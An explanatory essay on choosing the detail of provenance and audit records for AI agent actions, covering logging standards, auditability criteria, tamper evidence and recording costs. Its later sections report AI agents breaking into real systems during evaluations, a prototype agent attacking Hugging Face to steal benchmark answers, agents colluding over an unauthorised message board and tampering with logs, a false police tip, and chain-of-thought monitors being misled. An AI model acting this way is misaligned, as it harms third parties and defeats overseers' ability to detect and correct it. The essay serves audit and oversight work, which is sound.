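# How Detailed Should Provenance Records of AI Actions Be? Matching Detail to Risk, Reversibility and Audit Need

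## What is a provenance record, and what does its level of detail consist of?

A provenance record describes how a result or an action came about, including who or what acted, on which inputs, through which steps and under whose authority. Art dealers and archivists kept such records long before computers, mainly to settle whether an object was genuine. The standard description for data is *PROV-DM* (2013), published by W3C, the consortium that maintains the web's technical specifications. It defines provenance broadly enough to cover a web page, a painting or a car, and describes it as information people use to judge whether something is reliable.

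The same questions arise for AI agents, which are generative models connected to outside software so that they can plan a task and carry it out as well as write about it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, gives two examples of what an agent can do: look up a customer's purchases and complete a financial transaction. An agent run is everything the agent does between receiving a task and finishing it. A tool call is one request by the agent to outside software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines tool calls broadly, as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, which includes both looking up an address and sending money.

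In a hypothetical example, a city government gives one such agent three tasks in a day. The agent changes the login code of the city's payments software, pays a paving contractor €48,200 for an invoice that arrived by email, and reads a resident's claim for housing benefit and recommends that a caseworker refuse it. Each task is one run, and each run contains many tool calls. To make the payment, for example, the agent searches the mailbox, looks up the contractor in the supplier register and sends a request to the bank. Months later, a security engineer may want to know which lines of the login code the agent wrote. An accountant may ask where the contractor's bank account number came from, and the resident's lawyer may ask which document the refusal was based on. The audit need consists of these questions and the proof that the people asking them will require.

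### The supplier payment as a graph

The PROV model has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an invoice. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whatever bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the word is wider here than in "AI agent" and covers the finance officer and the city too. Named relations join the nodes and point from a result back towards its origins:

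```
bank confirmation      --wasGeneratedBy-->     sending the payment
sending the payment    --used-->               payment order
payment order          --wasGeneratedBy-->     preparing the payment
preparing the payment  --used-->               emailed invoice
preparing the payment  --used-->               supplier register entry
payment order          --wasDerivedFrom-->     emailed invoice
preparing the payment  --wasAssociatedWith-->  AI agent
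sending the payment    --wasAssociatedWith-->  AI agent
AI agent               --actedOnBehalfOf-->    finance officer
finance officer        --actedOnBehalfOf-->    the city
```

An accountant can start at the bank's confirmation and trace the payment back to the invoice. The "actedOnBehalfOf" lines lead from the software to the people whose authority it used, and under the W3C definition those people keep some responsibility for the outcome. Surapani and colleagues note that following these lines is the same as reconstructing the chain of delegation. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

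The "wasDerivedFrom" line needs more care than the others, because derivation requires use and generation but is not proved by them. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. In the payment, the agent used both the invoice and the supplier register, and the graph above does not show which of them supplied the account number. If the number came from the invoice, anybody who could fake an invoice could redirect the money. To record the source, the city would have to make the account number a separate entity with its own derivation line. Users of PROV choose whether to record that level of detail.

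PROV also has no way to test whether a record is true. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for the model, a PROV record holds somebody's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV.

### How provenance differs from logs and traces

A plain log has the nodes without most of the lines. It might show that the agent opened an email at 10:02, looked up the supplier at 10:03 and called the bank at 10:04, but not whether any of these steps depended on another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a June survey of 71 works, distinguishes logs, which people read to find out what happened, from execution graphs, which they read to find out what depended on what. Its example is an agent that reads a web page and later sends an email. A flat log records both events but doesn't show whether the recipient's address came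 from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

Engineers mostly monitor agents through observability traces, which have more structure than a log. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines a trace as the path of one request through an application. A trace is made up of spans, each covering one unit of work and recording its start and end time, an identifier, the identifier of its parent span and a set of attributes. From these an engineer can see that the call to the bank took place inside the payment run and how long it took. The parent-child link does not record that a payment was derived from an invoice. Optional span links can mark that one span led to another, but they do not distinguish kinds of influence as PROV's named relations do.

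The default settings for AI systems widen the gap. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should record that a tool ran, and preferably which tool. Recording the call's arguments and result is opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. By default the conventions also leave out instructions, model inputs and model outputs. No attribute on the tool span holds a permission or an approval. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a company newsletter, attributes this to the intended audience of developers looking for bugs. A team can add its own attributes to make a trace carry provenance, but the city would be wrong to assume that switching on tracing is enough.

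### The ladder of units

The designer of a provenance record has to choose its granularity, which means the smallest unit that gets its own record and how many facts to keep about each one. Wang and colleagues list the units for an agent's behaviour and match each to a use. A step here is one piece of the agent's work, such as a stretch of reasoning or a retrieval. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and a token is a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes.

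| Unit | In the city's case | Use, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The whole task of paying the contractor | Coarse audit |
| Step | Checking the invoice against the purchase order | Debugging |
| Tool call | The request to the bank | Safety enforcement |
| Parameter | The account number in that request, and its source | Safety enforcement |
| Claim | "The claimant's savings exceed the limit" | Tracing statements to their evidence |
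| Token | Each fragment of text in the refusal letter | Finest view, at the highest expense |

These pairings come from sorting published systems into categories, not from trials in which investigators used coarser and finer records, so they are only a sensible starting point. According to the survey, low-risk question answering over documents may need only claim-level links, which can be added afterwards, while high-impact tool use may need parameter-level records made during the run.

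Parameters and claims are also different kinds of detail, so the levels of detail don't run strictly from coarse to fine. The supplier payment has a few very important parameters and hardly any claims, while the housing recommendation consists almost entirely of claims. A single level of detail for the whole agent would therefore fit one of these tasks badly.

Products, like behaviour, can be recorded at several levels of detail. For a written recommendation, the levels are the document and its sections. For code, they are the commit, the diff and the line. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author and a date, a diff lists the exact lines that a change added and removed, and a line-level record attaches to each line the change that last touched it. The levels for behaviour and products do not correspond one to one, since one run may produce ten commits and the payment run produces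 none, so the record has to link them. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant whose log makes this link through files. Each tool call gets one line that names the run, the model, the inputs, and the files that the call read and wrote, with a fingerprint of each file's contents. With such a log, the security engineer could trace a version of the login file to the call that wrote it.

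### More detail can mean several things

Instead of moving down a ladder, the city could add detail by keeping the same units and recording more facts about each. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) takes this approach. Its record of an action has fields for what the model proposed, the approval, the exact command that ran, the observable outcome, hashes of the sources the agent consumed, the version of the agent's code and, where one agent worked for another, which agent asked which. It deliberately leaves out the model's raw reasoning. Recording the proposal separately from the execution lets an investigator see whether software in between altered the payment.

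A provenance record can also include actions that were attempted but blocked. *Pollard* (2026) checks each call before it runs and records every refusal. If the city's agent had first tried to send €480,200 and a spending limit had stopped it, a log of completed calls would not show the attempt.

Links between units are a separate aspect of detail, and Wang and colleagues argue that finer logging adds no new kind of link. An ordinary call log already records what each step used and produced. An auditor working out why an agent acted may also need to know whether a step *depended* on an input or whether a document *supports* a claim. Dependence is a counterfactual question, so answering it requires replaying the run without that input or tracking how information flowed through the system. Support is a judgement that somebody makes by reading both the document and the claim. Wang and colleagues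 would therefore keep logging at step level and put resources into replay and a protocol for making those judgements.

That seems right for the housing recommendation, but it holds for the payment only if the step log keeps each call's arguments and results, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. An engineer who replays the run needs the original account number to compare with the new one.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a system that links a claim to an exact passage in the tool output, using a hash, a position and a quotation. With such a link, the lawyer could go straight to the line of the bank statement behind the refusal, though people could still dispute whether that line supports the claim.

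Retention is another choice, and it can differ between parts of a record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes setting retention and access by the reader's role. An auditor needs policy versions and the scope of the agent's credentials, while an affected person should see only the action that involves them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends putting sensitive content in a separate store with its own access controls and keeping only a reference in the span. With this arrangement, the city could delete the resident's bank statements once the time for appeals has passed and keep the outline of the run for years. All of these additions take up storage and readers' attention and reduce privacy, which is a reason to decide on each one separately.

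### Observed, inferred and declared links

The same link can deserve more trust in one record than in another, depending on how it was established. An observed link is one that the software recorded as it happened (Wang and colleagues call it "instrumented"). An inferred link is one that a person or a model worked out afterwards. A declared link is the AI's report about itself, and the survey ranks it weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Logging a declaration does not make it more trustworthy. If the agent writes that it recommended refusal because of a savings statement, the log is good evidence that the agent wrote the sentence but poor evidence that the savings statement led to the recommendation.

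Brueckner and colleagues apply these labels to files. When a tool specifies the file it edits, the link is labelled observed. The recorder cannot inspect the inside of a script, so it compares the working folder before and after the script runs. It labels the resulting links observed, but downgrades them to inferred if a neighbouring step could account for the change. A link based only on the model's statement is labelled declared, and that label never changes. The agent has no tool that can write to this log, which matters because the log is used to check the agent.

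The two papers use "inferred" for different kinds of uncertainty. In K-Dense BYOK, it is uncertain which step changed a file. In the survey, it is often uncertain whether an input affected what the agent did, which is much harder to establish. Anyone comparing systems by their labels should check which meaning applies.

Self-reports can still be useful if there is an independent record to check them against. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent writes its own account while three separate interceptors capture tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. After the session, a reconciler compares the account with the captured data and scores how well they agree. The verification process, not the agent, writes that score into the record.

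### Hash chains and signatures

Protection against alteration is independent of everything above, so even a detailed record can have none. Most of the observability and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed keep detailed records without this protection. Their published descriptions mention no signing or tamper evidence, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the log.

The most common way to detect edits to old records is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from content, and changing one character of the content changes the hash. Each record in the chain includes the hash of the previous record, so editing an old record breaks the match from that point on. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package that builds such a chain for agents, and anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. The package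 stores arguments only as hashes and redacted summaries, so its records are well protected but contain fairly little detail.

An intact hash chain is evidence that nobody edited or reordered the records, but it does not show that they are complete. An operator can delete a day of records and recompute the hashes, and the file will still be consistent. Edits can be hidden the same way, so the chain is weak evidence against editing when the operator holds the only copy. Help Net Security describes a fix in which an outside witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash, so that any later deletion or rewriting of those records is noticed. The witness cannot detect actions that were never logged.

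A digital signature shows who stands behind a record by proving that the holder of a particular private key produced it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof of intent, which they regard as an open problem that more cryptography cannot solve. The finance officer may have signed an instruction to pay the month's approved invoices. Her signature ties her key to that instruction, but the agent's own reasoning came between the instruction and the account number that reached the bank, so the signature doesn't prove that she meant to pay that account.

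## What can an investigator establish at each level of detail?

When an agent's action comes into question, an investigator has to say what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain before anyone can defend such a verdict. The paper represents the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ) and attaches one condition to each of its five parts.

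| Part of the verdict | Condition | What it would mean for the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | The record shows that the agent sent €48,200, and to which account |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | It includes any blocked attempts, retries and approvals around the payment |
| ν, comply or violate | Policy checkability | It contains every fact that the city's payment rules refer to |
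| r, the responsible party | Responsibility attribution | It links the bank request to the agent and to the officer who delegated the task |
| σ, the integrity guarantee | Evidence integrity | An outsider could detect later changes to it |

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. In the paper's example of missing context, a policy check blocks an email that an agent tries to send. The agent then rewrites the message, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who sees only the email that went out can't tell whether the run was clean or the agent got around the check.

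Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when its scores on these conditions reach thresholds that the deploying organisation sets. The city could therefore use the definition to decide what to measure, but would have to decide for itself how much is enough. Under this definition, improving a score can never make a run less auditable, and privacy only constrains how the organisation collects and keeps evidence, so the framework by itself gives no reason to stop adding detail.

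### Coverage and fidelity

Action recoverability has two component measures, coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of needed facts kept for each recorded action. Suppose the payment run contains 20 relevant actions, and an investigator needs eight facts about each. A log that lists all 20 with only the tool's name and the time has 100% coverage and 25% fidelity. A log that keeps all eight facts, but only for the five calls to the bank and the supplier register, has 25% coverage and 100% fidelity. Both logs hold 40 facts, but the first would help someone looking for an unexpected action, while the second would help someone checking where the money went.

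Fidelity is easier to measure than coverage, because an auditor can inspect a recorded action and see which facts are missing. To calculate coverage, the auditor has to know how many actions took place, including unrecorded ones. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their measure, which does not distinguish a phase of a run that never happened from one that the software failed to record. They suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving a phase, but do not solve the problem.

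### Did the payment have the approval it needed?

The paper's central result concerns rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Checking such a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the run complied, the run broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. The last outcome has the symbol ⊥. Proposition 1 describes a situation in which ⊥ is certain. Let F be the set of facts that rule π requires, and let S be the steps whose recorded fields could help to decide it, including any approval steps. If S is not empty, then for a record L:

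```
if some fact f in F is missing from the recorded fields of every step in S,
then π(L) = ⊥
```

Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result. In practice, it means a city could log ten times as many events and be no closer to deciding the rule if none of them contains the missing fact.

Suppose the city requires a finance officer to approve any payment above €10,000 before the agent sends it. To check whether this rule was followed, an auditor needs to know the amount, the officer's decision, which payment it applied to, and when the approval was given and the payment sent.

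| Record | What it contains | Can the auditor decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Run level | "Pay paving contractor", start time, end time, "completed" | No. The amount and the approval are both missing |
| Call level | The names and times of calls to the mailbox, supplier register, approval system and bank | No. The agent contacted the approval system before the bank, but the auditor can't see what it asked, what the officer answered or how much money moved |
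| Parameter level | The same calls, with the order number, amount and account sent to the bank, and the officer's answer for that order number | Yes |

If the call-level log in the middle row also kept the officer's answer and the order number, the auditor could confirm that an approved payment complied without knowing the amount, since approval satisfies the rule for a payment of any size. The auditor would need the amount if the officer had refused or nobody had asked her. Whoever lists the facts needed to check a rule should therefore work through the cases where something went wrong, because a record designed for the ordinary case may not show whether the rule was followed in those cases.

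An approval missing from the log is also not good evidence of a violation unless the city has made its approval system the only way to approve payments. Otherwise, the finance officer might have approved the payment by telephone.

A record that is enough to check one rule may not be enough to check another. If the city also required account numbers to come from the supplier register, the auditor would need to know where the agent got the number, which the amount and the approval don't show. Some questions can't be turned into rules that a program can check. A program can test whether a caseworker opened the housing file before the refusal went out, but not whether the evidence justified the refusal.

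It is practical to make records that are good enough to decide such rules. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a gateway that intercepts each tool call before it runs and stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, adding milliseconds to each call. They judge that it meets four of the conditions and part of responsibility attribution, because it captures the session and the immediate caller but not the whole chain of delegation behind them. Their evidence that existing agents fall short is less direct. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of them involving tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They acknowledge that these findings measure security and that poor auditability is only inferred from them.

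### Finding the step that went wrong

An engineer investigating a failure often wants to know what caused it, as well as whether the agent broke a rule. If €48,200 went to the wrong account, the agent may have read a forged invoice, found an outdated register entry or copied the right number incorrectly. Wang and colleagues point out that the final result of a run does not show where a failure began, and that people studying failures often have to find the responsible step, component or agent within a long execution.

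A run-level record leaves all three explanations of the payment open. A list of calls shows where the agent could have picked up the wrong number. With the arguments and results, the engineer can compare the account number at each step and find where the wrong one first appears. If the emailed invoice already contained it, copying did not cause the error. This is a good reason to keep parameters, but it does not show how much time they save or how often people still misidentify the fault with the full record.

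Measuring that would require a controlled comparison. Researchers could give one group of investigators only the list of calls from failed runs with known faults, give another group the arguments too, and compare their accuracy and speed. None of the experiments Nian and colleagues present to support their framework has this design. They mention CatchBench, a benchmark that compares how detectable failures are from evidence available before, during and after a run, but it varies the timing of the evidence rather than its level of detail. Wang and colleagues catalogue 26 benchmarks and datasets, including TRAIL, which concerns debugging from traces, and find none that evaluates the complete provenance chain. A city choosing between call-level and parameter-level records therefore gets logical arguments from this work, but no estimate of how many more faults its engineers would find with the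 more detailed records.

Claim-level records don't show how an agent reached its conclusion. Wang and colleagues distinguish a support view, which links claims to their evidence, from a process view, which shows how the run unfolded, and they note that different runs can share the same support view. For example, the city's agent might read the resident's bank statement and conclude that her savings exceed the limit. Or it might start from a mistaken note in its memory that she is ineligible, then look for a document to justify a refusal. Both runs could end with the same sentence linked to the same line of the statement. The resident's lawyer could use that link to check whether the refusal has a basis, but would need the record of steps to discover that the agent had assumed she was ineligible before it read the statement.

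### What can be recovered when the logs are gone?

When people copy an agent's output into emails and case files, the information about its origin often gets lost. Implicit execution tracing tries to keep some of that information in the text itself. As Nian and colleagues describe it, the software uses a secret key to slightly adjust each agent's token probabilities, which gives the agent's text a statistical pattern. An auditor with the register of keys later slides a window along the text and scores each stretch against the patterns. The points where the best match changes mark where one agent's contribution ended and another's began.

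The researchers tested the method on groups of four to six agents, arranged in chains, stars and trees. It assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%, and its reconstruction of the order in which agents followed one another scored 0.912 to 0.949 on a similarity scale. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. The methods they compared it with scored 0% to 4.2%, so some signal apparently survived. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but this comparison is rough, because the other methods' low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than picking one agent from a list. Even so, an investigator could hardly hold a particular agent responsible with accuracy this low.

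At best, the method recovers only authorship and order. If three agents had drafted the housing recommendation, it might identify the one that wrote the paragraph about savings. It could not show which bank statement that agent had read, and Nian and colleagues say it cannot check policies or repair altered records. An organisation also has to add the signals as the text is generated, so it must plan for recovery before it loses any logs.

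### Does recorded reasoning show why an agent acted?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A full transcript preserves this text, which can look like a direct statement of motive.

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied too heavily on Claude's stated reasoning. The company had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions Claude received, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In its reasoning, Claude regularly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on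 what Claude had stated.

Anthropic changed its view after experimenting with the stored transcripts. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. The edits made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped the attack. Anthropic also showed individual tool outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

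The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. The model correctly identified in its reasoning that the target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted an attack. It attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised one, so the assumption seems to have contributed to the attack. In another incident, an internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. It carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so a reader of the original transcript alone might wrongly conclude that the model reliably stops.

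To do these reruns, the researchers needed not just the reasoning text but also the exact instructions and tool results that the model had received up to each point, and access to the same model. Their findings come from only a few incidents, which Anthropic investigated in its own models, so they show that stated reasoning can seriously mislead an investigator but not how often it does.

Software that reads the reasoning can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine chains of thought for sabotage and recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless to real people. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on.

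Investigators still have good reason to keep the reasoning. Anthropic calls reading it "useful but imperfect" and uses it as its main method of analysis. In the Mythos 5 transcript, researchers found several places where the model responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. Those remarks gave them a reason to doubt its stated belief that it was in a simulation. A record without raw reasoning, such as Agent Flight Recorder's, would have left out the misleading statements about a simulation, but also these remarks. Investigators can best use the chain of thought to form hypotheses, which they can then test against the recorded inputs and actions.

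### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days, but it still did not know which model had attacked it.

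The company's later technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers the approximately 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July that Hugging Face was able to recover. Hugging Face retrieved "some of the agent logs" from an outside computer that the agent had been using as a base, and matched them with records from its own platform. The total number of actions is unknown, so nobody can calculate from the published figures what share the timeline covers. The agent had administrator rights on the outside computer and could in principle have altered the logs there, but the account is credible because the logs match Hugging Face's own records.

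According to a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026), the agent made every destructive cloud request with the argument "DryRun=True", which tells the system to simulate an action without carrying it out. If the log had recorded only the names of the calls, the agent would have appeared to be trying to destroy infrastructure, when it was testing what it would be able to do. Fortune also reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so a record of only the successful ones would have omitted most of the attack, including the trial and error through which the agent found its way in.

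Some of the evidence was in the logs but unreadable, because the agent had split, scrambled and compressed its traffic. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and that Hugging Face recovered four times as many once it had reproduced the agent's key. Several security tools had also raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had connected them. Better logging would not have solved either problem, because the evidence had already been recorded.

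Hugging Face could establish from these records what the agent had reached. It found that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently related to a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, and inferred that the agent had been trying to steal the answers to a test. Identifying the attacker required records from OpenAI, where the agent had been running in an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as a research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI also needed information from Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

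Outside investigators then found that the intrusion was part of a much larger event. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, writes that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face and that agents had also tried to tamper with logs as part of their cheating. Hugging Face's summary of its timeline refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular. METR had noted that the transcripts it first received were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set in mid-August. An investigator with only the victim's records, or only part of the operator's, would have had a detailed account of only part of what happened.

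### Detection delay and the false police tip

Detection delay is the time between an action and someone noticing that it needs investigating. Nian and colleagues use a related measure, the time from a violation to a decision that it was one. They do not make this measure a condition of auditability, so a run can be fully auditable even if nobody audits it for months.

This is roughly what happened with a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an Anthropic test. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a message claiming to remember someone near the scene. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later,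 on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Both sides had a record of the false tip from the start. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police found the message in the website's tip records once they knew to look. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that Claude had left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police had little to trace from the tip itself.

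Anthropic's transcript contained much more, so the company could publish the wording of the tip and compare Claude's action with its instructions. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. A program could check the transcript for a login or a purchase, but whether a false murder tip counts as destructive is a matter of interpretation that more detail would not settle. On motive, Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic thought Claude had been creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The company says this reading may change with further analysis, and its experience with the cybersecurity incidents justifies that caution.

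Those earlier incidents had gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and found intrusions dating back to April. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations had detected them before hearing from the company. The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, and it revealed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could find the January intrusion in August only because it still had the transcript, which a six-month deletion rule would have removed.

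## Why not record everything?

The January intrusion is a good argument for recording everything. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and found the first three intrusions within a day. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about the misconfiguration that gave Claude internet access, so they could not have written a rule in advance to preserve evidence of it.

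A uniform rule is also simple and hard to get around. If the city kept full details only of payments above €10,000, someone could hide a €15,000 payment by splitting it in two. Staff would also have to classify every new tool, and an auditor who found a gap in the record would have to work out whether the rules had allowed it, whereas any gap is a fault if everything must be recorded. Cheap storage adds to the rule's appeal.

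Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) come close to this position in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They want organisations that use MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software, to log all tool calls, responses, user prompts and available reasoning. They work for companies that sell security and compliance tools, which may make them keener on logging than most. But even they recommend limiting how long logs are kept, summarising low-level events instead of recording every one, and redacting personal data and passwords.

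### Recording a tool call takes milliseconds

Recording tool calls hardly slows an agent down, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway that checks and records each call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, with a 95th percentile of 14.7 and a 99th of 23.1. A model response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. In a run of 200 calls with one model response before each, Aegis would add about 1.7 seconds to roughly 3 to 100 minutes of waiting.

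Most of that 8.3 ms delay probably comes from the network round trip, risk scan and policy check it includes, rather than from recording. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports separate times for the parts of a similar gateway. Writing a hash-chained record takes 0.73 microseconds, while a safety check by a language model takes about 358 ms, nearly 500,000 times as long. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a total of about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, or 0.02% of a one-second model response, measured on one laptop without heavy load.

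Where the software writes the record can matter much more. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports median times of 6.3 and 8.9 ms to write an audit entry to a database in a real product, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 ms in another environment. The product figures come from only 20 and 11 writes, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the Aegis delay. None of these tests varied the number of facts in each entry. Still, an account number and an amount add a few dozen bytes to a write the software already makes, so they are unlikely to change the delay much.

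### Recording the operating system costs far more

If the agent that changes the city's login code runs a script, a log of tool calls shows the command but not which files the script opened, which programs it started or which computers it contacted. To record those, the city would need software that monitors the operating system, ideally from inside its core, the kernel.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, August 2026) benchmarked open-source recorders on three tasks: handling 50,000 web connections, writing 50,000 files, and starting a small program 50,000 times. The researchers measured the extra processor time by comparing runs with and without recording, and estimated how many events were lost by counting a type of event whose true number they knew.

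| Recorder | Extra processor time | Share of events captured | Builds a provenance graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | 5.9% (network), 12% (files) | All | No |
| CamFlow | 55% (network), 45% (files) | About 5% (network), 4% (files), all (programs) | Yes |
| SPADE | 13.4% (programs) | 1% to 9% | Yes |

The four graph-building systems in the benchmark lost 90% to 100% of events in most tests. An organisation that installed one of them to record everything could end up with a graph that covers only 5% of events. The tests were demanding, though, and an agent that opens a few hundred files would put much less strain on a recorder.

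Monitoring more kinds of event doesn't seem to cause the losses. eAudit monitors 81 kinds of request to the kernel, the most of any system in the benchmark, and lost nothing. Houssel and colleagues attribute this partly to its design, which writes a raw stream of events without building a graph. The raw stream is hard to use because it contained 4.1 million links for the 50,000 program starts, about 82 per start. But an investigator could later build a graph from the part that matters, which seems better than losing most of the evidence while building the graph live.

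Leaving events out saves the most time if the recorder never captures them. In the program-starting test, Houssel and colleagues ran two identical workloads and kept records of only one. The overhead was 0.45% when the software ignored the other workload from the start, and 1.66% when it captured both and discarded the unwanted half later.

The record of a captured event can still be wrong. In the Linux version studied, 282 of the 407 kinds of request that a program can make to the kernel refer to data in memory that the program controls. A malicious program can sometimes change that data after the recorder reads it but before the kernel acts on it, so the record might show a harmless filename when the program opened a different file.

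A recorder outside the kernel is easier to install but can still slow the work it records. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested one that periodically checks which programs are running. For the same work, it increased the median running time by 409% (about 0.4 seconds) in the shortest test and 62% (about 2.6 seconds) in the longest. The tests involved only handling files and starting programs. Most agents also spend time waiting for a model, so the percentages would be smaller for them.

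The recorder also missed programs that finished between checks. When Wong and Chen ran a program that lasted about 16 ms, the recorder caught the program in 18 of 30 trials when checking every 20 ms, and in none of 30 when checking every 500 ms. If the program that carried out the agent's command is missing from the record and one similar program remains, the software can wrongly attribute the command to the remaining program.

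### How much storage does a run need?

Storage depends heavily on how the software saves the model's context, meaning all the text that the model has in front of it when it chooses its next step. Suppose a run makes 200 calls while its context grows evenly to 50,000 tokens, or 250 new tokens per call. If the software saves the whole context at each call, it stores

```
250 + 500 + 750 + ... + 50,000
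  = 250 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200)
  = 250 × 20,100
  = 5,025,000 tokens
```

At about four bytes per token, that comes to some 20 MB. If the software saves only what each call added, it stores 50,000 tokens, or 0.2 MB. The gap widens as runs get longer:

| What the software saves | 200 calls, 50,000 tokens | 400 calls, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole context at each call | 20 MB | 80 MB |
| Only the additions | 0.2 MB | 0.4 MB |

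The smaller record contains the same information, because anyone can rebuild the context at call 120 by joining the first 120 additions. This works only if earlier parts of the context are never changed or removed. Many agents shorten a long context by replacing old messages with a summary, and the recorder then has to save the summary and note which messages it replaced. Otherwise nobody could do what Anthropic did and rerun the model from a chosen point.

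If the city made 1,000 of the shorter runs a day, the wasteful method would use about 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk, and the economical method would use 73 gigabytes. So saving storage is a poor reason for the city to drop facts from its records, although storage becomes a major expense at the scale of the US trading audit trail.

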